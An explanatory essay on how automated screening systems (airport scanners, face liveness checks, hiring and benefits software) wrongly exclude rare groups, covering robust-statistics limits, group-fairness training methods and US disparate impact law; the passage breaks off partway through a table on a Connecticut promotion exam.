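Until 2023, an officer operating a full-body scanner at a US airport pressed a button to classify each passenger as male or female based on appearance, according to the Transportation Security Administration's *Transgender/Non-Binary/Gender Nonconforming*. A transgender woman could set off the alarm because of a body part that the software did not associate with women. Officers could not tell from the monitor whether the machine had detected a weapon or part of her body, so they might search her by hand.

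TSA received 298 complaints about its screening of transgender people between January 2016 and April 2019, or 5% of all complaints, according to a ProPublica count cited in Gizmodo's *Airport Body Scanners Have a Gender Problem*. Complaints are a poor guide to how often the scanners wrongly flagged transgender passengers, because many passengers don't know how to complain. GAO's *Aviation Security*, an audit for Congress, found that TSA had not collected better evidence. But TSA officials at all four airports the auditors visited agreed that scanners or other practices could single out some passengers more often, including transgender people, disabled people and people who wear religious headwear.

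Sherman (2023), a director of the audit office, testified to Congress in *Aviation Security* that classified TSA standards set a maximum false alarm rate for each type of machine. But a limit on the overall rate gives little protection to a small group.

In its public reply, TSA said that it screens people without regard to gender identity, but it also changed the software. In March 2022, TSA (2022) announced that it had $18.6 million to finish developing the update, test it and install it nationwide. By June 2023 the new version was running at about 340 airports, and officers no longer had to choose between two buttons. TSA had predicted that the update would halve false alarms while improving detection, which would mean that security had never required many of the old false alarms.

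The early figures fit that prediction. Officials told GAO that 27% of passengers received a pat-down at about 20 airports with the updated machines, compared with 52% of passengers in the 2022 fiscal year. But the first figure covers two months at selected airports, while the second covers a full year, and TSA had also relaxed its pat-down rules in May 2022. Neither figure separates transgender passengers from others, so they don't establish whether the update solved the problem that prompted the complaints.

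TSA used to let travellers ask for a pat-down by an officer who matched their gender identity. Since February 2025, pat-downs have depended on the biological sex of both the traveller and the officer, according to an Associated Press story carried by WSB-TV. Under that rule, a transgender woman who sets off a false alarm would be patted down by a man.

### Faces that cannot complete an identity check

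A bank that opens accounts online needs to check that a live person is in front of the camera, because a fraudster could hold up a photograph or play a deepfake. Engineers call this check liveness detection. Some systems require the customer to blink, smile or turn their head. Others examine the image, for example by measuring how light from the screen reflects off the face.

In July 2023, Pragya Prasun, an acid attack survivor, went to an ICICI Bank branch in India to open an account. The identity check was meant to confirm that a living customer was present. Staff could see that she was, but they insisted that she blink for the check, which she could not do, according to NDTV's *She Could Not Blink For Bank KYC*.

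Prasun and others took the matter to India's Supreme Court. *Access Denied?* (Simte, 2025) explains that in April 2025 the court ordered regulators and government bodies to make digital identity checks accessible to disabled people. The directions covered much more than blinking. Verdictum's *Supreme Court Issues Directions For Making Process Of Digital KYC Accessible* lists sign language interpretation, captions and audio descriptions among the options the authorities must provide.

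Che (2026) reports in *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* that the central bank amended its rules that August. By January 2026 the National Housing Bank was instructing housing finance companies to comply. Che points out that it is still unclear under the new rules what will happen when one of these customers next opens a banking app.

A similar failure affected one owner of a Google Pixel 9 phone, who has a small, receding jaw. When they tried to register their face, the phone kept displaying instructions to raise their chin. They gave up and unlocked the phone another way. Registration failed before the software could compare two images of their face, so a test of how accurately it compares images would not have counted the failure.

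Even a test that counts every rejection can fail to show that a system rejects everyone in a small group. Che cites a liveness product from iProov that wrongly rejected 0.14% of attempts, or 14 in 10,000, in laboratory tests for a 2024 certificate. The certificate gives no separate results for people with facial differences. If 10 of the 10,000 attempts came from people whose faces the software could never accept, it could reject all 10 and still have the same overall rate. The product may work well for people with facial differences, but the certificate doesn't show whether it does.

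The campaign group Face Equality International surveyed people with facial differences about facial recognition and got 60 usable replies. Among those who had tried each technology, it worked only sometimes, occasionally or never for 38% when unlocking a phone, 46% when using secure apps such as banking, and 58% at passport gates. People who have had trouble may be more likely to answer such a survey, so the figures probably overstate the problem. One respondent's iPhone usually recognised them but had difficulty at certain stages of healing, a failure that a laboratory would miss if it tested each volunteer only once.

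Manufacturers can remove some barriers with small changes. Apple lets people register their face without moving their head in a circle, and lets them turn off the requirement to look at the screen with their eyes open. Turning off that requirement removes a safeguard, and Apple lets the phone's owner decide whether to do so. A bank cannot leave that decision entirely to the customer, because the bank also bears the risk if someone else gets into the account.

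### How repetition turns an error into exclusion

Trying again helps when an error is random. If a glitch spoils 5% of attempts, about one person in 8,000 will fail three times in a row. Trying again did not help the applicant who stammers, because her speech was the same each time.

Applying elsewhere can fail for the same reason. Suppose ten insurers each wrongly reject a share *ε* of good applicants. The chance that all ten reject the same person is

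$$P(\text{rejected by all ten}) = \begin{cases} \varepsilon^{10} & \text{if their errors are independent} \\ \varepsilon & \text{if they all use the same software and data} \end{cases}$$

With *ε* at 5%, independent errors would shut out about one good applicant in ten trillion, while shared software would shut out one in 20. The average applicant receives the same number of wrongful rejections in both cases, and each insurer has the same error rate, so an audit of any single insurer would find no difference. This is one reason the lawsuit against Workday is important, since the company supplies hiring software to many employers.

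This can happen even if the insurers' errors aren't identical. If 1% of good applicants have a trait that every system handles badly, and all the other errors are random, about 1% will still be rejected everywhere. Auditors would have to follow people from one decision to the next to find them. TSA's figures of 52% and 27% are shares of passengers searched, so they don't show whether the same travellers are searched on every trip. About 340 airports use the same algorithm, so a traveller whose body reliably triggers it can't avoid the problem by switching airports. In India, survivors of acid attacks faced the blink requirement when they tried to buy SIM cards and when they tried to open bank accounts.

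Using a variety of systems helps someone who needs only one acceptance, such as a job applicant, but it can hurt someone who has to pass every check. If ten checks each wrongly reject 5% of people at random, about 40% of people will fail at least one. One respondent to the facial difference survey could use banking apps that relied on the phone's own face recognition. Then a bank required a separate registration that could not recognise them, so they could not make transfers.

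### Unequal surveillance and false alerts

Some groups also have more chances to look suspicious. A Danish social worker told Amnesty International that once a year the municipality asks families who receive benefits for disabled children whether their needs have changed. Municipalities and UDK also receive reports from neighbours, the police and the tax authorities. More checks can uncover more fraud, but they also turn up more innocent coincidences that look like fraud.

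Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, calculates how quickly those coincidences can accumulate. A system checks each person for *k* warning signs, such as having visited a place where a crime occurred, and flags anyone with at least *m* of them. An innocent person has a small chance *p* of showing each sign, so the expected number is *λ = kp*. The chance of a false alert is then approximately

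$$q = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{m-1} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^j}{j!}$$

In Pollanen's example, two neighbourhoods each have 100,000 innocent residents, and the system checks for 100 signs. A resident has a 0.5% chance of showing each sign in the lightly watched neighbourhood and a 2% chance in the heavily watched one, so residents average 0.5 and 2 signs respectively. The system flags anyone with three or more. The table gives the formula's results for that threshold and four others.

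| Signs needed for an alert | False alerts, lightly watched | False alerts, heavily watched | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39,300 | 86,500 | 2 |
| 2 | 9,000 | 59,400 | 7 |
| 3 | 1,440 | 32,300 | 22 |
| 4 | 175 | 14,300 | 82 |
| 5 | 17 | 5,300 | 306 |

At a threshold of three, people with four times the exposure receive more than 20 times as many false alerts. A twofold difference can have an even larger effect if the threshold is high. In another of Pollanen's examples, innocent people show an average of five signs, the threshold is 15, and the system flags about 226 in a million of them. By the same formula, doubling their exposure would raise that to about 83,000 in a million, roughly 370 times as many.

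Raising the threshold for everyone reduces false alerts in both neighbourhoods but increases the ratio between them. The operator could instead require six signs in the heavily watched neighbourhood and three in the other, which would produce similar numbers of false alerts (about 1,660 and 1,440). Pollanen objects that separate thresholds only express the unequal surveillance in another form, and that the real remedy is watching both neighbourhoods equally. The objection is fair, but the higher threshold would still spare about 30,000 innocent people an alert. It would also make the system miss more of the offenders who live in the heavily watched neighbourhood.

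The result assumes that each sign is either present or absent and is rare among innocent people, that the signs occur independently, and that the threshold stays fixed. Independence affects the ratio most. If the signs always appeared together, so that a person showed either all 100 or none, the heavily watched neighbourhood would have only four times as many false alerts. Real signs are probably partly correlated, since someone who visits one place often visits others nearby. Pollanen had no operational surveillance data to test the predictions. In an illustration with census records, a subgroup making up 2% of people produced 17% of the false alerts at a threshold of eight.

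### Case reports and human officials

Journalists and campaigners look for people whom a system has harmed, so their reports can't show how common the harm is. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference*, Treviranus (2024), who chairs the Canadian government's committee on standards for accessible AI, warns that impact assessments will therefore dismiss harms to disabled people as "anecdotal and insignificant" beside the benefits to the majority. That would be a mistake when the cause is clear. If a bank's system requires a blink, one failed check is enough to show that it will exclude anyone who can't blink. Counting these people helps the bank plan staffing for other kinds of check, but it doesn't need the count to know that the rule is faulty.

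It is less clear whether people would make better decisions without these systems. Some of the worst treatment that Amnesty International describes came from officials, with no sign that a model was involved. A municipality told a man married for 46 years that he should register as separated because his wife lived in a nursing home due to her disability. A caseworker told someone who had lost both legs that the disability was temporary. Staff at ICICI Bank could have accepted that Prasun was alive without the blink, but they insisted on it.

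Officials can also notice what a database leaves out. Before UDK existed, a Danish benefits office investigated a divorced couple who lived on different floors of the same building, shared an old car and ate together with their three children twice a week. The former head of the service argued to his staff that the two had separate lives and had simply made a good arrangement for the children. To find out whether such judgment is common, researchers would need to give officials and a model the same cases and compare their mistakes for each group. They would also need to include cases that neither had flagged, because overlooking fraud is also a mistake.

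## Can an algorithm tell a rare person from corrupted data or a changed population?

Robust statistics usually describes bad data with a model that the statistician Peter Huber proposed, which *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) gives in the form

$$P = (1-\varepsilon)\,Q + \varepsilon R$$

Here *P* is the distribution that produces the data, *Q* is the population of interest, *R* is contamination of any kind, and *ε* is the share of contamination.

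Suppose a dataset lists the number of long silences in each person's recording, and 97% of the values are 0 and 3% are 10. Perhaps everyone's true value is 0 and faulty equipment produced the 10s. Then *ε* is 3% and the population's mean is 0. But if the equipment works and 3% of people really have a value of 10, *ε* is 0 and the mean is 0.3.

If an engineer promises that an estimator can withstand 5% contamination, it has to return a value near 0 in case the population is uniform. If the population is diverse, that value is wrong by 0.3. Returning 0.3 would be wrong for the uniform population, and returning 0.15 would be wrong by 0.15 for both. The two populations produce exactly the same data, so no procedure that sees only the data can be right about both, however many values it collects.

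The data could also come from a population that has changed. Perhaps nobody had a value of 10 when the company built its model, but 3% of applicants do now. The mean is again 0.3, but in this case the company needs a new model.

*Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) proves a general version of this limit using the total variation distance between two populations, which is the share of one that would have to change to turn it into the other. If that distance is at most *ε*/(1 − *ε*), contamination can make the two populations produce identical data. The proof adds to each population some of what only the other has. When *ε* is 5%, the maximum distance is about 5.3%, so a population that contains a distinctive group of that size or smaller can look the same as one that doesn't. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) uses the same limit to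 work out the smallest error any estimator can guarantee.

A statistician can guarantee a smaller error by assuming more about the population. If the good data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the median's error under 5% contamination is only about 0.06, and no method can guarantee much less. But practically nobody in a bell-curve population is ten standard deviations from the mean, so a statistician who assumes a bell curve has already decided that such people are contamination.

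Small groups are also easier to corrupt. If 300 of 10,000 records come from one group, an attacker who controls 100 other records can assign them to that group, making a quarter of its apparent records fake. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (2021) proves that corruption makes it especially hard to learn a fair classifier when a protected group is underrepresented. The result covers every algorithm that learns from the corrupted data, including those that adjust the data before training or the decisions afterwards.

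### Information that breaks the tie

The proof assumes that the program has only the data. An organisation can often find out more, and six kinds of information are especially useful.

| Information | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Group labels | Whether the unusual records come from people who share a trait | The labels may be wrong, and a damaged record can carry a correct label |
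| Repeat measurement | Whether the pattern persists | A broken microphone also persists |
| Source of the record | Whether the unusual files share a device, place or sender | A speech clinic may send many genuine ones |
| Trusted clean sample | Whether genuine records can look like this | A small sample may include nobody from a rare group |
| Causal account of the outcome | Whether the unusual feature matters for the job | The account may be wrong, and an irrelevant feature can still be an error |
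| The person's own explanation | A cause that no sensor records | People may lie, or prefer not to disclose a disability |

Repeating a measurement can quickly distinguish a rare person from corrupted data. Suppose one applicant in 100 stammers and always fails the insurance company's quality check, while random glitches spoil 5% of everyone else's attempts. After one failure, the chance that the applicant stammers is about 17%. It rises to 80% after two failures and 99% after three. The hiring system closed the application after the third failed attempt, when the repeated failures were strong evidence that the recordings were accurate. The company could have asked her to try another device to rule out a broken microphone. Repetition also helps with preference labels, because a single choice can't show whether someone holds a minority view or made a mistake.

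A trusted sample has to be large enough to include rare people. If one applicant in 100 stammers, a random sample of 50 checked recordings has a 60% chance of including nobody who stammers. With 300 recordings, the chance falls to 5%. A company can check far fewer recordings if it deliberately looks for people who stammer, but then it has to know in advance which groups to look for.

Group labels have a similar weakness. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) notes that they may be self-reported, inferred from other data or wrong. When researchers corrupted the labels, the fairness method they were testing got steadily worse, but it remained much less biased than a method that ignored groups.

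### Three methods that rely on structure

Huber's model allows contamination of any kind. Real errors and real groups often have more structure, and methods that try to use it have to assume something about what a group looks like. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) points out that the problem has no general solution without any group information, because one can always define a group as the cases a classifier gets wrong, and the classifier's accuracy on that group is zero.

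Because rare people and errors can both have high losses, Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, proposed a method called GRASP that uses gradients instead. For a simple model that predicts a yes-or-no label *y* with probability *p*, the gradient for a record with features *x* is

$$(p - y)\,(x, 1)$$

For records the model predicts well, the error *p* − *y* and the gradient are both close to zero, so these records collapse into one cluster. The gradients of badly predicted records keep most of the information in the features *x*, so those records stay spread out. GRASP then runs DBSCAN, an algorithm that treats dense areas as clusters and isolated points as outliers. It discards the outliers and trains a new model to do well on whichever cluster it predicts worst.

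Zeng and colleagues assume that members of a group have similar gradients and that errors are isolated. When they flipped 5% of the labels in a small artificial dataset, worst-group accuracy was 80% with their method, GRASP, and 53% with ordinary training. GRASP also recovered the true groups much better than competing methods in Waterbirds, the bird photographs used to test poisoning defences. Yet its worst-group accuracy there was 69%, compared with 75% for a competing method that recovered the groups badly and 87% for a method given the true groups. On the COMPAS criminal records, GRASP improved on ordinary training by less than half a percentage point.

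The assumption can fail in two ways. An attacker who plants 50 similar files creates a dense cluster, which GRASP may treat as a group that needs help. Three people with the same unusual stammer may be too few to form a cluster. GRASP would then discard their data, much as the poisoning defence EPIc deleted most of the rarest images.

Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, started from Just Train Twice. They measured how far each example lies from the average of its class, using the model's internal representation *x*:

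$$M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu_y)^{\top}\,\Sigma_y^{-1}\,(x-\mu_y)}$$

Here *μ_y* is the average for class *y*, and *Σ_y* describes how the class varies in each direction. The researchers removed the most distant misclassified examples before giving the rest extra weight, because they assumed the distant ones were mostly errors or impossible to learn.

They tested this on two language tasks in which models rely too heavily on words such as "not". On MultiNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, worst-group accuracy rose from 75.5% to 77.3%. On FEVER, where it checks claims against evidence, worst-group accuracy was about 50% with or without the change. The outlier filter removed almost nothing from the worst-served group in MultiNLI, but in FEVER it removed many examples from the class containing that group. This suggests that the method helps a minority group most when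 the filter removes few of that group's examples.

The researchers also read 100 outliers from each dataset and found wrong labels on 24 from FEVER and 10 from MultiNLI. Among other examples, the error rates were 1 in 100 for FEVER and 4 in 100 for MultiNLI. Distance is therefore a reasonable way to choose which examples to check, but deleting outliers unread would remove mostly correctly labelled examples.

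Jain and colleagues' method, D3M, examines what each training example does to the model. It needs a small validation set with group labels. For each training example *i*, the researchers estimate *τ(g)_i*, the amount by which that example improves predictions for group *g*. They combine these estimates into a score that gives more weight to groups with a higher loss *ℓ_g*:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau(g)_i}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}$$

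They then delete the examples with negative scores and retrain. The method assumes that the joint effect of the examples is close to the sum of their separate effects.

In one test, a model judged whether people in celebrity photographs were young or old, using data with too few old women and young men. D3M raised worst-group accuracy from 57% to 76% by deleting about 10,000 photographs, whereas balancing the groups would have required deleting 30,000. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 58% to 87%. A version that finds groups automatically reached 76% on the celebrity photographs and 81% on Waterbirds, although on one language dataset the researchers had to choose the relevant pattern by inspection.

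But D3M scores a record by its effect on the chosen groups, and an accurate record can have a bad effect. Photographs labelled both "young" and "grey hair" had some of the lowest scores. Many of the low-scoring photographs were mislabelled, such as platinum blond hair labelled grey, but some young people do go grey. When the researchers deleted every photograph in five such combinations, worst-group accuracy rose to 68%. An engineer could therefore report a large gain in fairness after deleting everyone in an unusual group that nobody had measured.

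### Comparing new data with a checked sample

The best recent methods also rely on a small set of examples whose groups are known. In *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) use such a set to adjust the weights of examples in a much larger set without group labels. They estimate how a small increase in each example's weight would affect the worst-served groups, then raise or lower the weight accordingly. Worst-group accuracy was on average one percentage point higher than with the best earlier method that used the same number of group labels.

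POTER, from Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, copes much better with wrong labels. On Waterbirds, the reference set consists of checked photographs of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The program calculates the cheapest way to rearrange the training data to match the reference set, comparing only photographs with the same label. Each training example gets a number *f_i*, which shows how the total cost would change if that example counted for more. Its weight is then

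$$w_i = \frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}}$$

where *τ* controls how much the weights vary. A genuine photograph of a waterbird on land resembles the reference photographs with its label, so it gets a high weight. A landbird mislabelled as a waterbird doesn't resemble them and gets a low one. On average, waterbirds on land counted for about ten times as much as under equal weighting.

The table compares POTER's worst-group accuracy with that of KNN-RAD, an earlier method that corrects labels using similar examples. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair.

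| Data and added errors | KNN-RAD | POTER |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, none | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| Waterbirds, 30% of all labels | 68.9% | 85.3% |
| Waterbirds, 60% of minority labels | 7.5% | 78.3% |
| CelebA, none | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| CelebA, 30% of all labels | 70.2% | 78.2% |
| CelebA, 60% of minority labels | 63.7% | 84.8% |

KNN-RAD does so badly on Waterbirds because an example's neighbours are misleading when most of its minority group's labels are wrong. POTER can still compare each example with photographs that someone has checked. These results show that a program can separate rare cases from errors fairly well if it has good examples of the rare cases.

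Such examples may be hard to get. Jain and colleagues note that the validation set in the standard version of Waterbirds contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Few companies will have that much checked data about their rarest applicants. Jo and colleagues describe groups that are missing from the reference set as an open challenge. If the insurance company's reference set included nobody who stammers, POTER could give the applicant's recording a low weight for the same reason it gives errors a low weight.

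Other methods try to avoid using group labels. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes one that flags training examples whose classification is fragile. On Waterbirds it found 70% of the minority photographs, but 293 of the 462 it flagged came from the majority. *ProME* (2026) describes another that constructs groups from the inputs and class labels alone. But claims that a method needs no group labels may apply only to training. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares several such methods but uses group labels to choose the final version of each. Zeng and colleagues point out that DORO did no better than ordinary training when its designers chose the final model without group labels.

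Theoretical guarantees require similar information. In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao and Li (2026) prove that an efficient algorithm can handle arbitrary label errors and changes in group sizes at the same time. Their proof covers a model with a single artificial neuron, and the algorithm needs a separate sample from each group.

### Returning several answers

When the data fit several explanations, a program can return an answer for each. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies this approach, called list-decodable learning. In this setting, only a share *α* of the data is real, and the rest could be anything. If *α* is one half, the fake data may be a shifted copy of the real data, and nobody could tell which half is real. A program can still return both possible means. More generally, it succeeds if it returns at most *m* answers and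 at least one is accurate.

A little trusted data can then be enough to identify the right answer. The number of trusted examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, *m*, so doubling the list adds just a few. But the list has to contain a good answer, and earlier methods often produced only rough ones. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) studies when a program can produce lists with more precise answers.

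Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups*, applied the idea to populations with several groups. Each of *k* groups makes up a share *w_i* of the data, and outliers make up a share *ε*. If the outliers outnumber the smallest group, they can form clusters that look just like it. To be sure of including every real group, the list must contain at least

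$$k + \frac{\varepsilon}{\min_i w_i}$$

answers. With seven groups, the smallest of them 2% of the data, and 12% outliers, that is 13 answers, of which six may describe groups that don't exist. Dmitriev and colleagues give an efficient method whose lists are close to this minimum length when the groups are far enough apart. In tests with these proportions it did as well as or better than common clustering programs, but all the data were synthetic.

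In the insurance company's case, such a program could report clusters of unusual recordings without deciding which are damaged. An employee could listen to a few files from each cluster and keep the clusters that contain real speech. This would take much less time than listening to every rejected file and would protect people whose recordings resemble one another.

The approach is less useful for someone who is unique. If one person in 10,000 forms a group of their own and 5% of the data could be corrupt, the formula allows for 500 false groups, one for every corrupted record. The employee would therefore have to check every outlier individually.

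### When the data change over time

Comparing this month's data with last month's can show that something has changed. Suppose the insurance company gets 1,000 recordings a month, and the number with long silences rises from 10 to 100. Any reasonable monitoring tool would detect the increase, but the count alone would not show whether the company had attracted more applicants who stammer or a software update had damaged the sound on a popular headset.

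The standard correction for a changed population, as Liu and colleagues explain, multiplies each training example's weight by

$$\frac{P_{\text{use}}(x, y)}{P_{\text{train}}(x, y)}$$

If recordings with long silences rose from 1% of the data to 10% and nothing else changed, each would count ten times as much in training, and every other recording about 0.9 times as much. This reweighting is right if the applicants have changed. If the headset is causing the silences, the company would be giving ten times as much weight to recordings that resemble broken ones.

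For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues studied how organisations deal with this problem by holding seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. In five of the seven sessions, participants said they could easily detect a shift but had trouble telling a technical failure from a harmless change. One said that monitoring a rise or fall is not hard, but the numbers "naturally go up or down".

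To find the cause of an alert, some teams asked business analysts, who knew about marketing campaigns, supply problems and new trends. The monitoring systems did not record these events, so someone had to ask about each alert. None of the teams had adopted the more advanced methods researchers have proposed, such as causal diagrams that help trace a shift to its source.

Four groups described tracking customer segments separately. In one case, predictions shifted in every segment at once, which suggested an internal fault. The team traced the shift to an outage in a system that supplied its data. A shift in a single segment is harder to interpret because it could come from a local event, such as a national holiday, or from a fault that affects only the devices those customers use.

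Mistakes in either direction can do harm. One practitioner described a model that retrained itself on a temporary pattern and then performed worse when the pattern disappeared. Another said a team took a few months to notice that one of its filters was excluding a quarter of the data. A filter that excludes only the 1% of applicants who stammer could easily go unnoticed for years.

Outcomes would help show whether a filter is wrong, but the system's own decisions can hide them. A company that rejects everyone with long pauses never learns how well those people would have done the job. Some of the teams left a small random share of cases alone and observed what happened, while others said that regulation or business risk ruled this out.

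Leest and colleagues recorded what practitioners said about their work and did not check it against dashboards or incident reports. They also recruited partly through their own contacts, so the study can't show how common these practices are across industry. It does show that even teams with an advanced monitoring platform may depend on someone who knows about events the data doesn't record.

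## How does disparate impact law test a rule that screens people out?

When the data cannot show whether an unusual applicant is unsuitable or has been misjudged, US employment law determines who must supply more evidence. Its main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits employers with 15 or more workers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other statutes cover age and disability. The applicant who stammers would rely on the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which allows a separate kind of claim that doesn't depend on group statistics.

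Title VII prohibits both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic, as when a manager rejects applicants for being Hispanic. Disparate impact means harm to a protected group from a neutral rule that the employer cannot justify, and it requires no proof of intent. Suppose the insurance company's software marks people down for pausing before answering. It has no information about anyone's origins, but people speaking their second language may pause longer, so the rule could reject more Hispanic applicants than white ones.

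The company cannot fix this by giving Hispanic applicants a lower pass mark. Since 1991 Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race, sex or national origin. Throwing out the results can also be unlawful. After white firefighters did better than others on promotion exams, the city of New Haven discarded the scores because it feared a disparate impact suit. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong evidence that it would lose such a suit. Employers have more freedom while designing a test, when they can consider how to make it fair to everyone.

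### Griggs v. Duke Power

Disparate impact law began with a case about a Duke Power station in North Carolina. Until 1965, the company employed Black workers there only in the labour department, where the highest-paying job paid less than the lowest-paying job in any other department. The company had required a high school diploma for most other departments since 1955. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees who wanted to work outside the labour department. It soon let existing employees without a diploma transfer if they passed the tests.

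In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. When another employer used a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 6% of Black candidates. Duke Power had not studied whether the diploma or the tests predicted good work. Employees who had neither finished high school nor taken the tests were still doing their jobs well in the departments that now had these requirements.

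In Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the workers, even though the lower courts had found that the company had not meant to discriminate. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Title VII prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". An employer could keep a requirement that excluded more Black applicants if it was related to job performance, which Duke Power had failed to show. The company's records of who had a diploma may have been accurate, but it was wrong to assume that a diploma showed who could do the work.

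### The three steps in the statute

In 1989 the Supreme Court made these cases harder to win. It held in Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio that an employer only had to produce some evidence of a business reason, and the workers then had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate. Congress reversed that part of the decision in 1991 and wrote the test into Title VII. A claim that goes to trial now has three steps, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel describes in its opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

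The applicant must first prove that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. She has to identify what is excluding Hispanic people, such as the penalty for pauses, and not just show that the insurance company employs few of them. If she can prove that the parts of the decision process can't be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. That could matter for software that combines hundreds of features into a single score.

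The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The insurance company might show that, among the people it hired, those who paused less went on to settle claims faster. A study of call-centre staff would be much weaker evidence if the job were mostly writing letters.

Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, which is another practice that serves the employer's purpose with less adverse effect on the group. For example, she might show that scoring a transcript of the answers predicts performance as well as scoring the pauses does, and passes more Hispanic applicants.

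Lawyers disagree about how good the alternative has to be. Suppose the pause score is right about 80% of applicants and the transcript score about 79%, or that each transcript costs an extra two dollars. The Office of Legal Counsel holds that the alternative must be equally effective, taking cost into account, and that the employer should win if it is reasonably debatable whether the alternative meets that standard. On that view, the insurance company could probably keep its pause score.

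The statute does not contain the words "equally effective." Congress told courts to apply the concept of an alternative practice as the law stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Wards Cove decision. The Office relies partly on Wards Cove for its standard, although the justices in that case were quoting a 1988 opinion.

### The four-fifths rule

Title VII doesn't specify how large a difference between groups has to be to count as disparate impact. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate.

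Suppose 800 white and 200 Hispanic applicants take the insurance company's test, and 480 of the white applicants and 90 of the Hispanic applicants pass. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, so the ratio is

$$\frac{90/200}{480/800} = \frac{0.45}{0.60} = 0.75$$

This ratio is below 0.8, so the agencies would generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact. The company would have met the four-fifths rule if 96 Hispanic applicants had passed.

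The ratio takes no account of the number of applicants, so courts also ask whether chance could explain the difference. They often measure it in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{p_a - p_b}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_a}+\frac{1}{n_b}\right)}}$$

Here *p_a* and *p_b* are the two selection rates, *n_a* and *n_b* are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the overall pass rate, here 57%. The result is about 3.8 standard deviations, and courts usually look for more than two or three. With a tenth as many applicants, 48 of 80 white applicants and 9 of 20 Hispanic applicants would pass. The ratio would still be 0.75, but the difference would be only 1.2 standard deviations, which could easily arise by chance.

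The four-fifths rule compares groups' pass rates, which can hide a large difference in their failure rates. If a quality check passes 99% of white applicants and 85% of Hispanic applicants, the ratio is about 0.86, which meets the rule's 0.8 threshold even though the check rejects Hispanic applicants 15 times as often. Anomaly detectors usually flag only a small share of cases, so they can meet the rule easily. The Guidelines still allow a difference that meets the rule to count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

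### When a group is too small to count

Suppose half of all applicants pass a test, and all four members of a rare group fail. If the test treated them like everyone else, the chance of this would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{16} \approx 6\%$$

Statisticians commonly ask for a probability below 5% before they rule out chance. So even if the test excluded everyone in the group, the figures would not prove that it treats the group differently.

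The table shows how many members of a group would all have to fail before the probability fell below 5%. That number depends on how many people pass.

| Share of all applicants who pass | Members who must all fail |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |

Employers often hire only a few applicants in a hundred, so a rare group may never have enough applicants at one company to show a disparity. A test that most people pass requires fewer cases, but the way the group was chosen still matters. If an auditor checks 50 groups of four people and half of all applicants pass, all four members will fail in about three of the groups by chance. An applicant who starts with four people she knows were rejected and then looks for a trait they share has even weaker evidence.

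Combining small groups gives a larger sample but can hide the problem, as when 147 disabled applicants pass and the three who stammer fail. The Guidelines deal with small groups mainly by excluding them from the annual adverse impact checks expected of employers, which cover only groups that make up at least 2% of the local labour force or the relevant workforce.

Plaintiffs can sometimes use data on a larger population to show that a rule has a disparate impact. Alabama required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. In Dothard v. Rawlinson (1977), the Supreme Court relied on national figures showing that the two requirements together would exclude about 41% of women and less than 1% of men. The plaintiff did not need to count the women Alabama had turned away, because national data on height and weight already existed. Comparable figures probably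 don't exist for how long people with a rare speech condition pause in a recorded interview.

### A balanced result doesn't excuse a discriminatory stage

An employer might try to defend a biased screening test by correcting for it later. Connecticut tried this in the 1970s. It gave a written exam to candidates for promotion to supervisor in its welfare department and eliminated those who failed. Four Black employees who had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years failed the exam and sued.

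| Stage | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
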